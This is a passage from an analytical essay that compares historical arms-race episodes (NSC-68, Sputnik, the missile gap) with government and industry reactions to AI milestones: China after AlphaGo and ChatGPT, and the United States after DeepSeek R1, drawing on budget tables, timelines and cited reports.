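On the day of the hydrogen-bomb decision, Truman also ordered a review of American strategy in light of the Soviet Union's new capability. Nitze led the drafting of the resulting National Security Council report, *NSC 68*, a secret document completed in April 1950. *NSC 68* called for a rapid build-up of American and allied strength. It argued that American atomic weapons would deter less as the Soviet arsenal grew, so the West would need more conventional forces. The secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told the drafters to leave out the cost. Nitze privately expected it to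 be about $40 billion a year, roughly three times the existing military budget.

Truman sent NSC-68 back for cost estimates instead of adopting it. On 4 May, eight months after the Soviet test, he told reporters that the next defence budget would be smaller and said, "We are not alarmed in any sense of the word" (Truman Library, *The President's News Conference*, 1950). Later that month the defence secretary told his staff that they could go on preparing their budget without letting NSC-68 interfere.

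North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June. Ojserkis's figures show the change:

| Fiscal year | Military budget planned before the Korean War | Final military budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1951 | $13.1 billion | $48.2 billion |
| 1952 | $13.7 billion | $56.9 billion |

Most of the increase wasn't needed for the fighting in Korea. In November 1950, when American commanders thought they had nearly won, the military chiefs lowered their estimates of the troops they would need. The budget for 1952 still came to almost $40 billion, because the government was preparing to defend western Europe. The invasion had persuaded Truman that Moscow would let an ally use force, and the same thing could happen in divided Germany.

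The political scientist Samuel Huntington thought that Truman had privately accepted NSC-68 before the Korean War but believed Congress wouldn't pay for it. Ojserkis replies that Huntington gave no source, and that Truman was more eager than Congress to cut spending. Truman had refused to spend money that Congress had approved for the air force. His later statements conflict. In 1951 he told Congress that the increase should and would have come without Korea, though on a smaller scale. Two years later he told a journalist that, without the war, the United States would have "completely disarmed".

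The budgets fit Ojserkis's reading better. The Soviet bomb gave officials a reason to plan a build-up, and their plans shaped what the government later bought. But the government did not fund the build-up in the ten months after the test, and the increase in spending depended on the invasion of South Korea. Comparing only 1949 with 1952 would wrongly credit the bomb alone.

### Sputnik

Sputnik surprised the American public more than it surprised the government. In July 1955 the White House had announced that the United States would launch a satellite during the International Geophysical Year, a scientific programme that ran from July 1957 to the end of 1958. The Soviet Union soon announced a similar plan. An American army rocket launched in September 1956 might have put a small satellite into orbit if it had carried a working final stage. But the administration had given the job to a navy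 project, Vanguard, partly so that the satellite wouldn't compete with military missiles.

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957. The satellite weighed 84 kilograms and did little except transmit a radio signal, but the rocket that carried it could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In November a second Sputnik, weighing about half a ton, took a dog into orbit. In December the United States first tried to launch a Vanguard satellite, and the rocket exploded on the launch pad.

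Congress and President Eisenhower responded to Sputnik within a year. In January 1958, Eisenhower asked for about $1.3 billion more for defence. The National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) opened that October, built around an existing aeronautics agency with about 8,000 staff and a yearly budget of about $100 million. NASA received roughly $330 million for its first fiscal year and $960 million for 1961.

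NASA's budget passed $5 billion only in fiscal 1964, after President Kennedy had committed the country to a Moon landing in May 1961. His commitment came six weeks after the Soviet Union put the first person in space and five weeks after a failed American-backed invasion of Cuba. Sputnik may have made the United States more sensitive to later Soviet successes, which is the lasting change one would look for based on Richardson's equations. But the largest sums followed the 1961 spaceflight, under a different president who badly needed a success.

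The National Defense Education Act of September 1958 authorised about $1 billion over four years for student loans, fellowships and the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. A House subcommittee had begun hearings on student aid two months before Sputnik. Earlier bills for federal aid to education had failed because of disputes over racial segregation, religious schools and local control. After Sputnik, supporters could present the spending as defence, and they included "Defense" in the act's title. Sputnik helped them pass a measure they already wanted, much as American AI companies now use China to argue for policies that suit them.

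Sputnik affected the missile programme least. Eisenhower had made the Atlas, the first American intercontinental missile, a top national priority in 1955, and work on the Titan, Thor, Jupiter and Polaris missiles had begun by the end of 1956. Sputnik did accelerate the existing Polaris programme, as the navy brought forward deployment of the submarine-launched missile from 1963 to 1960. Total defence spending rose from $45.4 billion in fiscal 1957 to $49 billion in 1959, then fell slightly. The increase, about 4 per cent a year before adjusting for inflation, was below the rate that Wallace considered normal in peacetime, so by that measure Sputnik didn't start an arms race.

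### The missile gap

In November 1957 a panel that Eisenhower had appointed before Sputnik delivered the Gaither report, named after its first chairman. Nitze again helped draft it. The panel urged about $44 billion of extra spending over five years, more than half of it on fallout shelters. Eisenhower rejected most of the programme, but the report's contents leaked, and his critics began to accuse him of letting the Soviet Union build a dangerous lead in missiles.

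Official forecasts seemed to support them. In a declassified estimate from August 1958, the intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles within three years of deploying its first, which they expected in 1959. They based this on what Soviet industry could build, not on missiles anyone had seen. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting about mass production. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in his 1960 election campaign.

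In August 1960 American satellites began to return photographs of Soviet territory. By September 1961 US intelligence agencies had cut their estimate of the current Soviet missile force to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number of operational launchers was probably about four, and the United States had more.

Analysts had underestimated the Soviet bomb programme in 1949, when it was nearly finished. A decade later they greatly overestimated a Soviet missile programme that had barely started. Belief in a missile gap increased the pressure for more American missiles, but correcting the estimate didn't end the build-up. The Kennedy administration went on to plan a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles, fewer than the air force had wanted.

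### How far the precedents apply to AI

Governments ran both atomic projects and paid for the rockets, so Truman's refusal to raise the budget was enough to hold back the American response until June 1950. Most of the money in AI is private, so a president has no such control over it, and the national effort could be huge even if the government's budget stayed flat.

AI progress is easier to see than the Soviet bomb programme was, but harder to see than Sputnik, whose signal amateur radio operators could pick up. Governments may judge a rival's unreleased models from estimates of its chips, electricity and talent, and these estimates can be too high or too low, as they were for Soviet uranium and missiles.

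AI is much easier to copy than the bomb was. Even with stolen designs, the Soviet Union needed mines, reactors and years of industrial work to build one. A rival can avoid most of that effort by using an open-weight model. Training the next frontier model is more like the Soviet problem, because it requires compute that another country can try to withhold. The 1949 test is a reason not to assume that such restrictions are working just because the rival has shown no results yet.

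AI also has no agreed finish line. It was clear what counted as building an atomic bomb or putting a satellite in orbit. Artificial general intelligence has no comparable test, so two governments could disagree about whether anyone had reached it or whether a monopoly had begun. Even in the atomic race the goal changed, because about five months after the Soviet test Truman ordered work on a bomb up to a thousand times as powerful.

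## China after AlphaGo and ChatGPT, 2016 to 2024

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a computer program made by DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one in Seoul. Google had bought DeepMind, a British company, in 2014. Go is a board game from ancient China with more possible positions than there are atoms in the known universe, so many people had thought machines could not master it. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie of China, the best player in the world, by three games to none. On 20 July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

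Many writers have treated this sequence as cause and effect. The South China Morning Post's *'Made in China 2025'* calls Ke Jie's defeat a "Sputnik-like moment" that spurred a state-directed Chinese effort to catch up.

### The case for AlphaGo as China's Sputnik

The best-known account of AlphaGo's effect on China comes from Kai-Fu Lee, who runs a venture-capital fund in Beijing. In an excerpt from his book *AI Superpowers* (2018), he writes that more than 280 million people in China watched AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, while most Americans barely noticed it. He describes an AI "fever" that spread overnight to investors, students and company founders. Before March 2016 was over, two Chinese associations had held a forum on the match in Beijing, and Fortune (2016) reported that Chinese scientists planned to challenge AlphaGo by the end of the year.

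China's share of global investment in AI start-ups rose from 11 per cent in 2016 to 48 per cent in 2017, when the American share was 38 per cent, according to Singer and Sheehan's *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025).

The State Council's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan set goals for three dates. The figures below come from *Full Translation* (2017) by DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy.

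| Year | China's intended position | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | The world's primary AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion) | Over 10 trillion yuan |

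Two professors who had advised the government on AI told the New York Times that the Go defeats played a role in these ambitions, according to Quartz's *China got a wake-up call on AI*. The Verge's *China and the US are battling* (2017) adds that the professors helped shape the plan. Their testimony is the best evidence for a link because they saw the work firsthand. But both articles rely on the same newspaper report and the same two unnamed people, and "a role" could mean that the matches prompted the plan or only that they helped win support for it.

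### What China had already planned

Ke Jie's defeat came too late to have prompted the plan and could have affected only its final wording. On 11 March 2017, more than two months before the match, the science minister, Wan Gang, told reporters that the government was drafting a national AI plan and would set up a special research fund, according to South China Morning Post's *Beijing to release national artificial intelligence development plan* (2017). By late June he was saying that the draft was ready, as Meng reported in *Beijing set out artificial intelligence development plans*.

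Lee Sedol's defeat is a better candidate, since it came a year before Wan's announcement, but China already had policies on AI by then. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) lists two from 2015. Made in China 2025 covered robots and semiconductors. Internet+, which the government announced eight months before the match, was a programme to bring the internet into the rest of the economy and included support for leading AI companies. The science ministry had also funded related research through two older programmes, 863 and 973.

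In May 2016 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, issued the *"Internet Plus" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action Plan* (2016). Although it came only two months after the AlphaGo match, the plan carried out the previous year's Internet+ policy. It called for Chinese AI to keep pace with the rest of the world by 2018, lead it in some applications and supply a market on the order of 100 billion yuan.

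The 2017 plan's goals for 2020 are very similar. They are again parity and an industry of somewhat more than 100 billion yuan, with two more years to reach them, although the two sums don't measure quite the same thing. The plan also added a longer horizon and the aim of world leadership. If AlphaGo changed Chinese policy, it probably did so by raising the ambition of an effort that had already begun.

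During the Ke Jie match, MIT Technology Review's *China's Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country's AI Future* reported that the government had pledged to invest about $15 billion in AI by 2018. This number seems to come from the 2016 plan, which set a target of 100 billion yuan, or roughly $15 billion, for the size of the market. The reporter may have mistaken that target for a promise of public money. If so, the figure would greatly overstate the state's reaction to AlphaGo.

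Much of the plan's technical content came from Pan Yunhe, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Engineering. In *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (2016), he proposed five lines of research:

- AI that learns from big data
- the combined intelligence of crowds online
- systems that work across text, images and sound
- close cooperation between people and machines
- autonomous machines

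All five reappear in the 2017 plan under nearly the same names, and Pan later led the committee that advised the government on carrying it out. He thought AI had entered a new stage mainly because of the spread of the internet and sensors, the growth of data, and demand from cities and industry, though he also described AlphaGo as a breakthrough that had raised expectations. He noted that Google, Microsoft and other large technology companies had bought about 140 AI firms since 2011.

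American policy may have influenced China's AI plan more than AlphaGo did. In October 2016 the White House published a report on preparing for AI and a strategic plan for AI research, and in December it added a report on automation and the economy. In the opening chapter of China's plan, the State Council observed that the "major developed countries" had made AI a major strategy and were issuing plans for it. The chapter names neither the United States nor AlphaGo, but that description fits the White House reports and not a Go match. If those reports prompted the plan, China was reacting to announcements by the American government, and could have done so without any laboratory's advance.

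Chinese companies also wanted a plan. In the week Wan spoke, the founders of the search company Baidu, the phone maker Xiaomi and the carmaker Geely called for government support and saw a chance for China to overtake the United States. American companies later made the same argument about China.

*China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) gives three readings of the plan by analysts who translated it. Rogier Creemers, of the Leiden Asia Centre, said it was "not a moonshot" because it lacked the single clear objective of the American Moon landing. He saw it as a long wish list, with some phrases included only to soothe rival parts of the bureaucracy. He also thought Chinese officials cared more about domestic problems, such as the cost of health care in an ageing country, than about world domination. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster thought the science ministry,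 whose influence was waning, was using AI to stay relevant.

Elsa Kania gave the most weight to rivalry, arguing that China's leaders saw AI as a core part of international competition and that the plan was detailed and well funded enough that China might surpass the United States. But none of these analysts mentioned AlphaGo. CNAS's *China's AI dreams* (2018) likewise found that the ambitions "came as little surprise" after years in which innovation had been one of the leadership's favourite words.

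The jump in start-up funding doesn't settle the matter either. Kai-Fu Lee presents it as a response to the plan, but more than half of 2017 had passed when the plan appeared. According to Singer and Sheehan, the government had been building up its own venture-capital funds since 2005, adding an average of 238 a year between 2013 and 2018, and the plan steered this system towards AI. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent had also been investing in AI for years. When the government named an AI "national team" of four companies in November 2017, it gave each company a field that the company was already working in.

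China would probably have produced a national AI plan without AlphaGo, though perhaps a less ambitious one. The plan changed how the state worked. Sixteen agencies joined an office to carry it out, provinces and cities wrote their own versions, and a development zone in Wuhan set up a fund of 200 million yuan a year. It was uncertain whether such measures would last, since earlier national drives for big data and the "internet of things" had petered out.

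### How ChatGPT changed the generative-AI rules

By 2020 many people in the Communist Party believed that China had largely caught up with the United States in key areas of AI. Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and Chinese researchers published more AI papers than those of any other country. The government was also tightening its control over technology firms. In November 2020 it stopped the payments company Ant Group from selling shares, and the following April it fined Alibaba $2.8 billion. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, wrote rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

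OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 was a capability milestone that, in Singer and Sheehan's account, showed that China had fallen behind despite years of heavy investment. Sheehan had earlier written for the Carnegie Endowment (2024) that China's leaders were "acutely concerned" about falling further behind and were pushing hard to catch up.

The CAC, however, began by proposing strict rules. Its draft regulation on generative AI, published on 11 April 2023, would have required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data. Nobody could meet that standard for a model trained on billions of web pages.

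Chinese scholars held meetings and published proposals for softer wording. Companies lobbied more quietly, especially Baidu, which had released its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users a month before the draft. On 13 July the CAC and six other agencies published the final rules, the Interim Measures, which took effect on 15 August. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) calls the three months between the draft and the final version unusually quick.

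| Subject | Draft of April 2023 | Final rules of July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI to serve the public in China | Serving the public only; research and in-house use are exempt |
| Training data | Developers must ensure that data is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Developers must take effective steps to improve these qualities |
| Identity of users | Providers must verify it | No such duty |
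| Profiling of users | Restricted | No such restriction |
| Forbidden output | Providers must filter it and retrain the model within three months | Providers must stop it, correct the model and report it, with no fixed deadline |
| Penalties | Fines of up to 100,000 yuan | Existing laws apply; no separate fine |

*China Issues Measures on Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, highlights duties on identity and profiling that the agencies dropped. *China's Cyberspace Administration Releases "Interim" Rules Regulating the Use of Generative AI* (2023), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, points to a new principle of giving "equal importance to development and security". The exemption for research let laboratories train and test models without meeting rules that the CAC had written for public chatbots.

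The final rules still required providers to keep out politically forbidden content, and any service that might influence public opinion needed a security assessment and a filing with the CAC. But companies now had a route to the market, and they filed 64 generative-AI services with the CAC in 2023 and 238 in 2024. These numbers depend on the speed of approval as well as the number of new products, and several services can run on one model.

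Much of the early money came from large Chinese companies. By early 2024 Alibaba alone had invested in five model developers: Zhipu AI, Baichuan AI, 01.AI, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, according to a timeline by MERICS, a German institute that studies China. Yi-34B, a model by 01.AI, topped an international ranking of open models in late 2023, then drew controversy over how it had credited the architecture of Meta's Llama 2. The American lead thus made catching up easier, because Meta had published a model others could learn from.

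Only part of this was a response by the Chinese state. ChatGPT's popularity had shown companies everywhere that people wanted chatbots, and Alibaba and Baidu had commercial reasons to build them whatever the government thought about the United States. The government contributed by making its rules workable, a narrower reaction that is easier to trace.

China also became more active in international talks. In October 2023 it published its Global AI Governance Initiative, and in November it attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but the talks stalled, partly because the Americans brought technical experts to discuss safety while the Chinese sent mostly diplomats with other priorities. China took part in these talks while still trying hard to catch up, unlike the discouraged follower in the race models.

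### Loosening when behind, tightening when ahead

Singer and Sheehan see the events of 2023 as part of a cycle. They argue that China's leaders loosen control when they feel technologically weak, so that companies can grow, and reassert it when they feel strong. Economic growth also affects the cycle, because a government can more easily burden its companies when the economy is doing well. Singer and Sheehan divide the years since 2017 into four periods.

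| Period | View of China's AI | Economic growth | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Go-Go Era", 2017 to early 2020 | Behind and catching up | About 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
| "Crackdown Era", 2020 to late 2022 | Level or ahead in key areas | 2.3% in 2020, 8.4% in 2021 | Fines, investigations, rules on algorithms and deepfakes |
| "Catch-Up Era", late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind after ChatGPT | 3.1% in 2022, 5.4% in 2023 | Softer generative-AI rules, a national AI law delayed |
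| "Crossroads Era", from early 2025 | Close to the best after DeepSeek R1 | Weak | Early signs of tighter control |

If they are right, the action-reaction dynamic works through regulation, and an American milestone makes Beijing more lenient with its own companies. A Chinese milestone would make Beijing stricter, which might slow those companies down. In Richardson's equations, a state never holds its own side back merely because it feels confident.

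But the Chinese economy was so weak in 2022 and 2023 that the government had reason to relax its rules anyway. Growth in 2022 was the second lowest in at least forty years. Property investment fell by 10 per cent, some local governments couldn't pay salaries, and people protested against the pandemic lockdowns. Youth unemployment reached 21.3 per cent in June 2023, and the government then temporarily stopped publishing the figure. Many in China also feared that the American chip controls of October 2022 would cripple its AI industry.

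The government was easing pressure on technology companies outside AI too. On 12 July 2023, the day before the generative-AI rules appeared, Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese policy, reported that China's second-ranking leader had given strong public support to the "platform economy", which covers the big internet companies, many of which had little to do with chatbots. The government wanted online shops and ride-hailing firms to help revive growth, so it would probably have gone easier on AI developers as well, even if no American company had been ahead.

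The NDRC's role in the rules supports the same explanation. It signed them second, after the CAC and ahead of five other agencies, and in China this order indicates influence. During these years the NDRC was also pressing for checks on how new regulations would affect business confidence. Other accounts emphasised rivalry, including Bloomberg's *China Unveils Final Version of Generative AI Rules* (2023), which attributed the looser wording to China's need to compete for global leadership in AI.

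When the CAC published its severe draft in April, ChatGPT had been out for more than four months and the economy was already weak, so neither can explain on its own why the rules had changed by July. Between April and July, scholars and companies objected to the draft, and the NDRC gained a say in the rules. Falling behind and slow growth probably made officials more willing to listen, but people inside China had to make the case for change. If different agencies had been in charge, the same American milestone could have led to different rules.

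The earlier periods help a little to separate the two explanations. Between 2017 and 2020 the economy grew steadily, yet the government imposed few rules on AI while it thought the country was behind. This supports the view that technological confidence matters independently of growth. It also weakens Singer and Sheehan's claim that confidence and growth first moved in opposite directions in 2025, because they describe China's economy as growing well in 2017, when the government thought the country was behind. They also acknowledge a simpler explanation for the light regulation of those years, which is that the technology was new and regulators hadn't yet worked out what to do about it.

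Growth alone doesn't easily explain the crackdown, which began in 2020, when the pandemic had cut growth to 2.3 per cent. But Singer and Sheehan also connect it to Xi Jinping's campaign against inequality and to the party's centenary in 2021, and confidence in Chinese AI can't explain why the government treated private tutoring companies just as harshly.

Some controls don't follow the cycle. In 2023, when China was behind and its economy was weak, the government restricted access to Hugging Face, the leading international site for sharing open AI models, even though Chinese developers relied on it and objected. Approvals sped up in 2024, which Singer and Sheehan attribute partly to the CAC's growing confidence that it could control what chatbots wrote. They also suggest that officials came to see chatbots as less threatening than social media, because a forbidden answer reaches one user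 instead of millions.

The theory rests on only four periods, all defined after the fact, so it is easy to fit to what has already happened. The period that began with R1 is a better test, because China's leaders again felt confident while the economy was still weak. By mid-2025 Singer and Sheehan pointed to signs of tightening. Officials were reportedly screening DeepSeek's would-be investors, some of its staff had reportedly handed in their passports, and new rules required companies to label AI-generated content. But local governments and state-owned companies were also rushing to use DeepSeek's models, with Beijing's encouragement. Singer and Sheehan thought it was too early to say whether control or growth would take priority.

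## The United States after DeepSeek R1, 2025

R1 gave Chinese leaders new confidence in their country's AI, and it alarmed American investors. On 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release, Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, lost $589 billion in market value. Over the rest of the year the Trump administration loosened AI rules and American technology companies spent record amounts on data centres, but Trump had promised looser rules, and the companies had announced higher spending, before R1 came out.

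### What R1 showed

R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model in September 2024 with an early version of o1. R1 reasoned about as well as o1, according to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use or modify it, even commercially.

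DeepSeek also published its method. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its researchers explain that they started from V3, a general model that the company had released in December 2024, and trained it on problems whose answers a computer could check, such as mathematics and programming. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem. A correct final answer earned a reward, whatever the steps that led to it. Training then made the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely, in proportion to this number:

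advantage = (answer's reward − group's average reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If 12 are correct, each correct answer scores only about +0.6. The model therefore learns most from its rare successes on hard problems. Nobody has to write out solutions for it to imitate.

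During training, the first version, R1-Zero, went from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. But its output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added training on example conversations and human preferences to produce R1.

Soon after R1's release, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek later denied training R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI, though it accepted that the web pages used to train V3 might contain some text written by OpenAI's models. If OpenAI was right, R1 is weaker evidence of what a Chinese laboratory could do on its own.

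### What the published cost covered

Journalists widely reported V3's estimated training cost, less than $6 million, as R1's. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek calculated a cost of $5.576 million by multiplying 2.788 million GPU hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. The GPUs were Nvidia H800s, which were made for the Chinese market under American export rules.

DeepSeek said this sum excluded its earlier research and trial runs. It also excludes salaries, the cost of buying chips and, presumably, the cost of making an unreleased R1-series model that DeepSeek had used to improve V3's reasoning. Training R1 itself added about $294,000, according to figures DeepSeek published with a version of the R1 paper in Nature in September 2025.

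Trial runs can use a lot of compute. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on an American open model, reports that its developers tested four values of a single setting for one stage of training. Each test ran on 256 chips for 36 hours, so the four took almost 37,000 chip-hours in total. The paper cites DeepSeek's $5.576 million as an example of a single dollar figure that gives an incomplete picture of what it takes to build a model.

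The number of GPU-hours, however, is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses the usual formulas relating a model's size and training data to the compute it needs, and predicts about 2.5 million GPU-hours for V3, close to what DeepSeek reported. V3 was still very efficient. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours, 11 times as many as V3, on better chips and performed no better.

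Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that week that V3's cost was roughly in line with a years-long decline in training costs. He said one of Anthropic's own leading models had cost tens of millions of dollars to train. Many people were comparing DeepSeek's figure with billions of dollars, but those billions paid for whole companies, including their research, staff and data centres.

### Why markets fell

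V3 and its training cost had been public for a month before Nvidia's shares fell, but many more people had noticed DeepSeek by late January. Tim Fist, of the Institute for Progress in Washington, later told a US House committee that DeepSeek's free chatbot app had risen quickly to the top of app-store rankings. On 26 January the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment".

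Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent the next day, cutting its market value by $589 billion. This was the largest one-day loss for any company in American stock-market history, more than twice the previous record of about $279 billion, according to a Bloomberg report in The Edge Singapore.

R1 made investors doubt the heavy spending on AI infrastructure, as Investing.com explained in *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). If a good model needed far fewer chips, Nvidia would sell fewer. Investors also worried about greater competition, which NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap* emphasises. Competition could make American companies try harder, but doubts about infrastructure could lead them to spend less.

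That evening, President Trump told Republican members of Congress in Florida that DeepSeek should be a "wake-up call for our industries" and that they needed to focus on competing to win. He also called a cheaper method good news, because American companies might get the same results for less money.

### Cheaper models and higher spending

Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, responded to the worry about spending by predicting that demand for AI would soar as it became more efficient. He was drawing on the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's consumption of coal because people found so many more uses for them.

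Lower prices don't always raise total spending. If the price of using AI falls by 90 per cent and people use five times as much, spending halves. OpenAI (2025) told the White House that March that the price of a given level of AI capability was falling about tenfold every year and that lower prices led to "much more use". At that rate, spending rises only if use grows more than tenfold a year, and OpenAI didn't say how fast use was growing.

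Reasoning models strengthen the reply because they use more compute for each answer. R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, reaching hundreds or thousands of words and word fragments. Nvidia made the same point on the day its shares fell by praising R1 as an example of *test-time scaling*, which means getting better answers by doing more computation after training. Nadella and Nvidia both stood to gain if customers believed them.

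The four largest American spenders soon gave investors updated plans. Their figures cover all kinds of buildings and equipment, but AI accounted for most of the growth.

| Company | Guidance before 27 January 2025 | First guidance afterwards | Later in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About $80 billion in the year to June 2025 | No change | Spent about $88 billion in that year |
| Meta | $60–65 billion | No change | $70–72 billion |
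| Alphabet | More than in 2024 | About $75 billion | $91–93 billion |
| Amazon | More than in 2024 | About $100 billion | About $125 billion |

Microsoft and Meta provide the best comparison because they had already given spending figures, and both kept them when they reported results on 29 January. Mark Zuckerberg told investors that it was too early to know what DeepSeek meant for Meta's spending on infrastructure. Meta had announced its spending range on 24 January, after R1's release but before the market fell, and had been telling investors since the previous autumn to expect a large increase.

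On 4 February, 15 days after R1's release, Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced that it would spend $75 billion in 2025. Analysts had expected about $58 billion, and it had spent about $52 billion in 2024. This is better evidence that R1 made the companies spend more, but a company could hardly have planned another $17 billion of data centres in 15 days.

A little evidence also supported the opposite view. In February, analysts at the bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled some data-centre leases. Microsoft said it still expected to spend the $80 billion, and it ended up spending more. When the companies raised their guidance later in the year, they mainly cited demand for cloud computing and a shortage of capacity. Meta also cited higher hardware prices. R1 clearly didn't reduce spending, but the figures contain no evidence that it increased spending.

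R1's effect is easier to see in what the laboratories released. On the day of the market fall, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, welcomed the new competitor and said his company would bring some releases forward. A few days later he said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about sharing its models. In August OpenAI published two open-weight language models, its first since 2019. It was reacting to a commercial rival that gave away a similar product, and it might have reacted the same way if DeepSeek had been in California.

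### What was already under way in Washington

The timeline below gives each American measure one of three labels. "Before R1" means the government or company had announced or promised the measure by 20 January 2025. "Plausibly hastened" means R1 may have changed the measure's timing or content, but there is no firm proof. "Openly justified" means the people responsible cited DeepSeek when they acted.

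| Date | Event or measure | Relation to R1 |
|---|---|---|
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3 | – |
| 3 January 2025 | Microsoft announces $80 billion of spending | Before R1 |
| 14 January | President Biden orders agencies to offer federal land for AI data centres | Before R1 |
| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1; Trump revokes Biden's 2023 order on AI | Before R1, as a campaign promise |
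| 21 January | OpenAI and its partners announce Stargate | Before R1 |
| 23 January | Trump orders a review of Biden-era AI rules and an AI Action Plan | Before R1, in its main aim |
| 24 January | Meta announces $60–65 billion of spending | Before R1, except for the exact figure |
| 27 January | Nvidia loses $589 billion; Trump makes his "wake-up call" remark | Openly about DeepSeek |
| From 31 January | Texas, then other states, ban DeepSeek's app from government devices | Openly justified |
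| 4 and 6 February | Alphabet and Amazon announce their spending | Before R1, except for the exact figures |
| 23 July | The White House publishes the AI Action Plan | Before R1 in its main aim; parts plausibly hastened |
| 5 August | OpenAI releases open-weight models | Plausibly hastened |
| 30 September | A federal testing centre publishes an evaluation of DeepSeek's models | Openly justified |
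| 11 December | Trump signs an order against state AI laws | Plausibly hastened, through lobbying |

Stargate was already under construction when R1 came out. At the project's announcement in January 2025, Trump mentioned China, but only as a general competitor. He offered to use emergency powers to help the project get electricity. In September the partners named five more sites, bringing planned investment to more than $400 billion of the promised $500 billion. They had announced this expansion in January and were roughly on schedule.

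The order of 23 January was also part of an older plan. The Republican Party's election platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal Biden's AI order, which, among other things, made developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government. Trump repealed it on his first day in office. The 23 January order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), told officials to identify everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of "America's global AI dominance". Trump named neither China nor DeepSeek in it. He did complain about AI systems with "engineered social agendas", a partisan objection unrelated to any foreign rival.

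The same order, which Trump signed four days before the market fell, gave officials 180 days to write an action plan, so it was due on 22 July. The White House published it on 23 July. If R1 had made the plan more urgent, officials might have finished it early.

### The AI Action Plan

R1 may have influenced the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), though the plan doesn't name DeepSeek. In the introduction, three of Trump's advisers wrote that "just like we won the space race", America and its allies had to win the AI race. They credited Trump with rescinding Biden's "dangerous actions" on day one.

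The plan has three parts, on innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. All three mention China, according to the full text of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents.

- **Innovation.** The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) should test Chinese frontier models for "Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship".
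- **Infrastructure.** American energy capacity had stagnated since the 1970s "while China has rapidly built out their grid".
- **Diplomacy and security.** The government should "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies".

The tests of Chinese models are probably the most direct response to R1. Before DeepSeek's app became popular, few Americans used a Chinese chatbot, so the government had little reason to check one for propaganda. CAISI published its first such evaluation in September and found that DeepSeek's models were behind American ones in performance and security.

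Officials also wanted the United States to have "leading open models founded on American values", because such models could become global standards. R1 had just shown that a Chinese model could become one, so it probably influenced this goal. But Meta had already been arguing for American open models before R1, and the plan let developers decide whether to publish their models.

The most striking difference from the response to Sputnik is the lack of new money. Congress raised spending on science and education within a year of Sputnik's launch, whereas the Action Plan attached no new funding to its recommendations. In May 2025 the White House had asked Congress to cut the budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds much American basic research, by more than half, although it wanted to protect work on AI. Fist asked in his testimony whether DeepSeek was a "Sputnik moment" and recommended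 federal action on research, energy and talent. The government concentrated on removing obstacles for private companies, as it had said it would before R1.

It didn't restrict its rival consistently, either. Washington tightened its controls on chip sales to China in April and partly reversed itself in July.

### How companies used DeepSeek

In February the White House asked the public what the Action Plan should contain and set a deadline of 15 March for replies. Just Security reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and many others replied. OpenAI's submission of 13 March repeatedly mentions DeepSeek.

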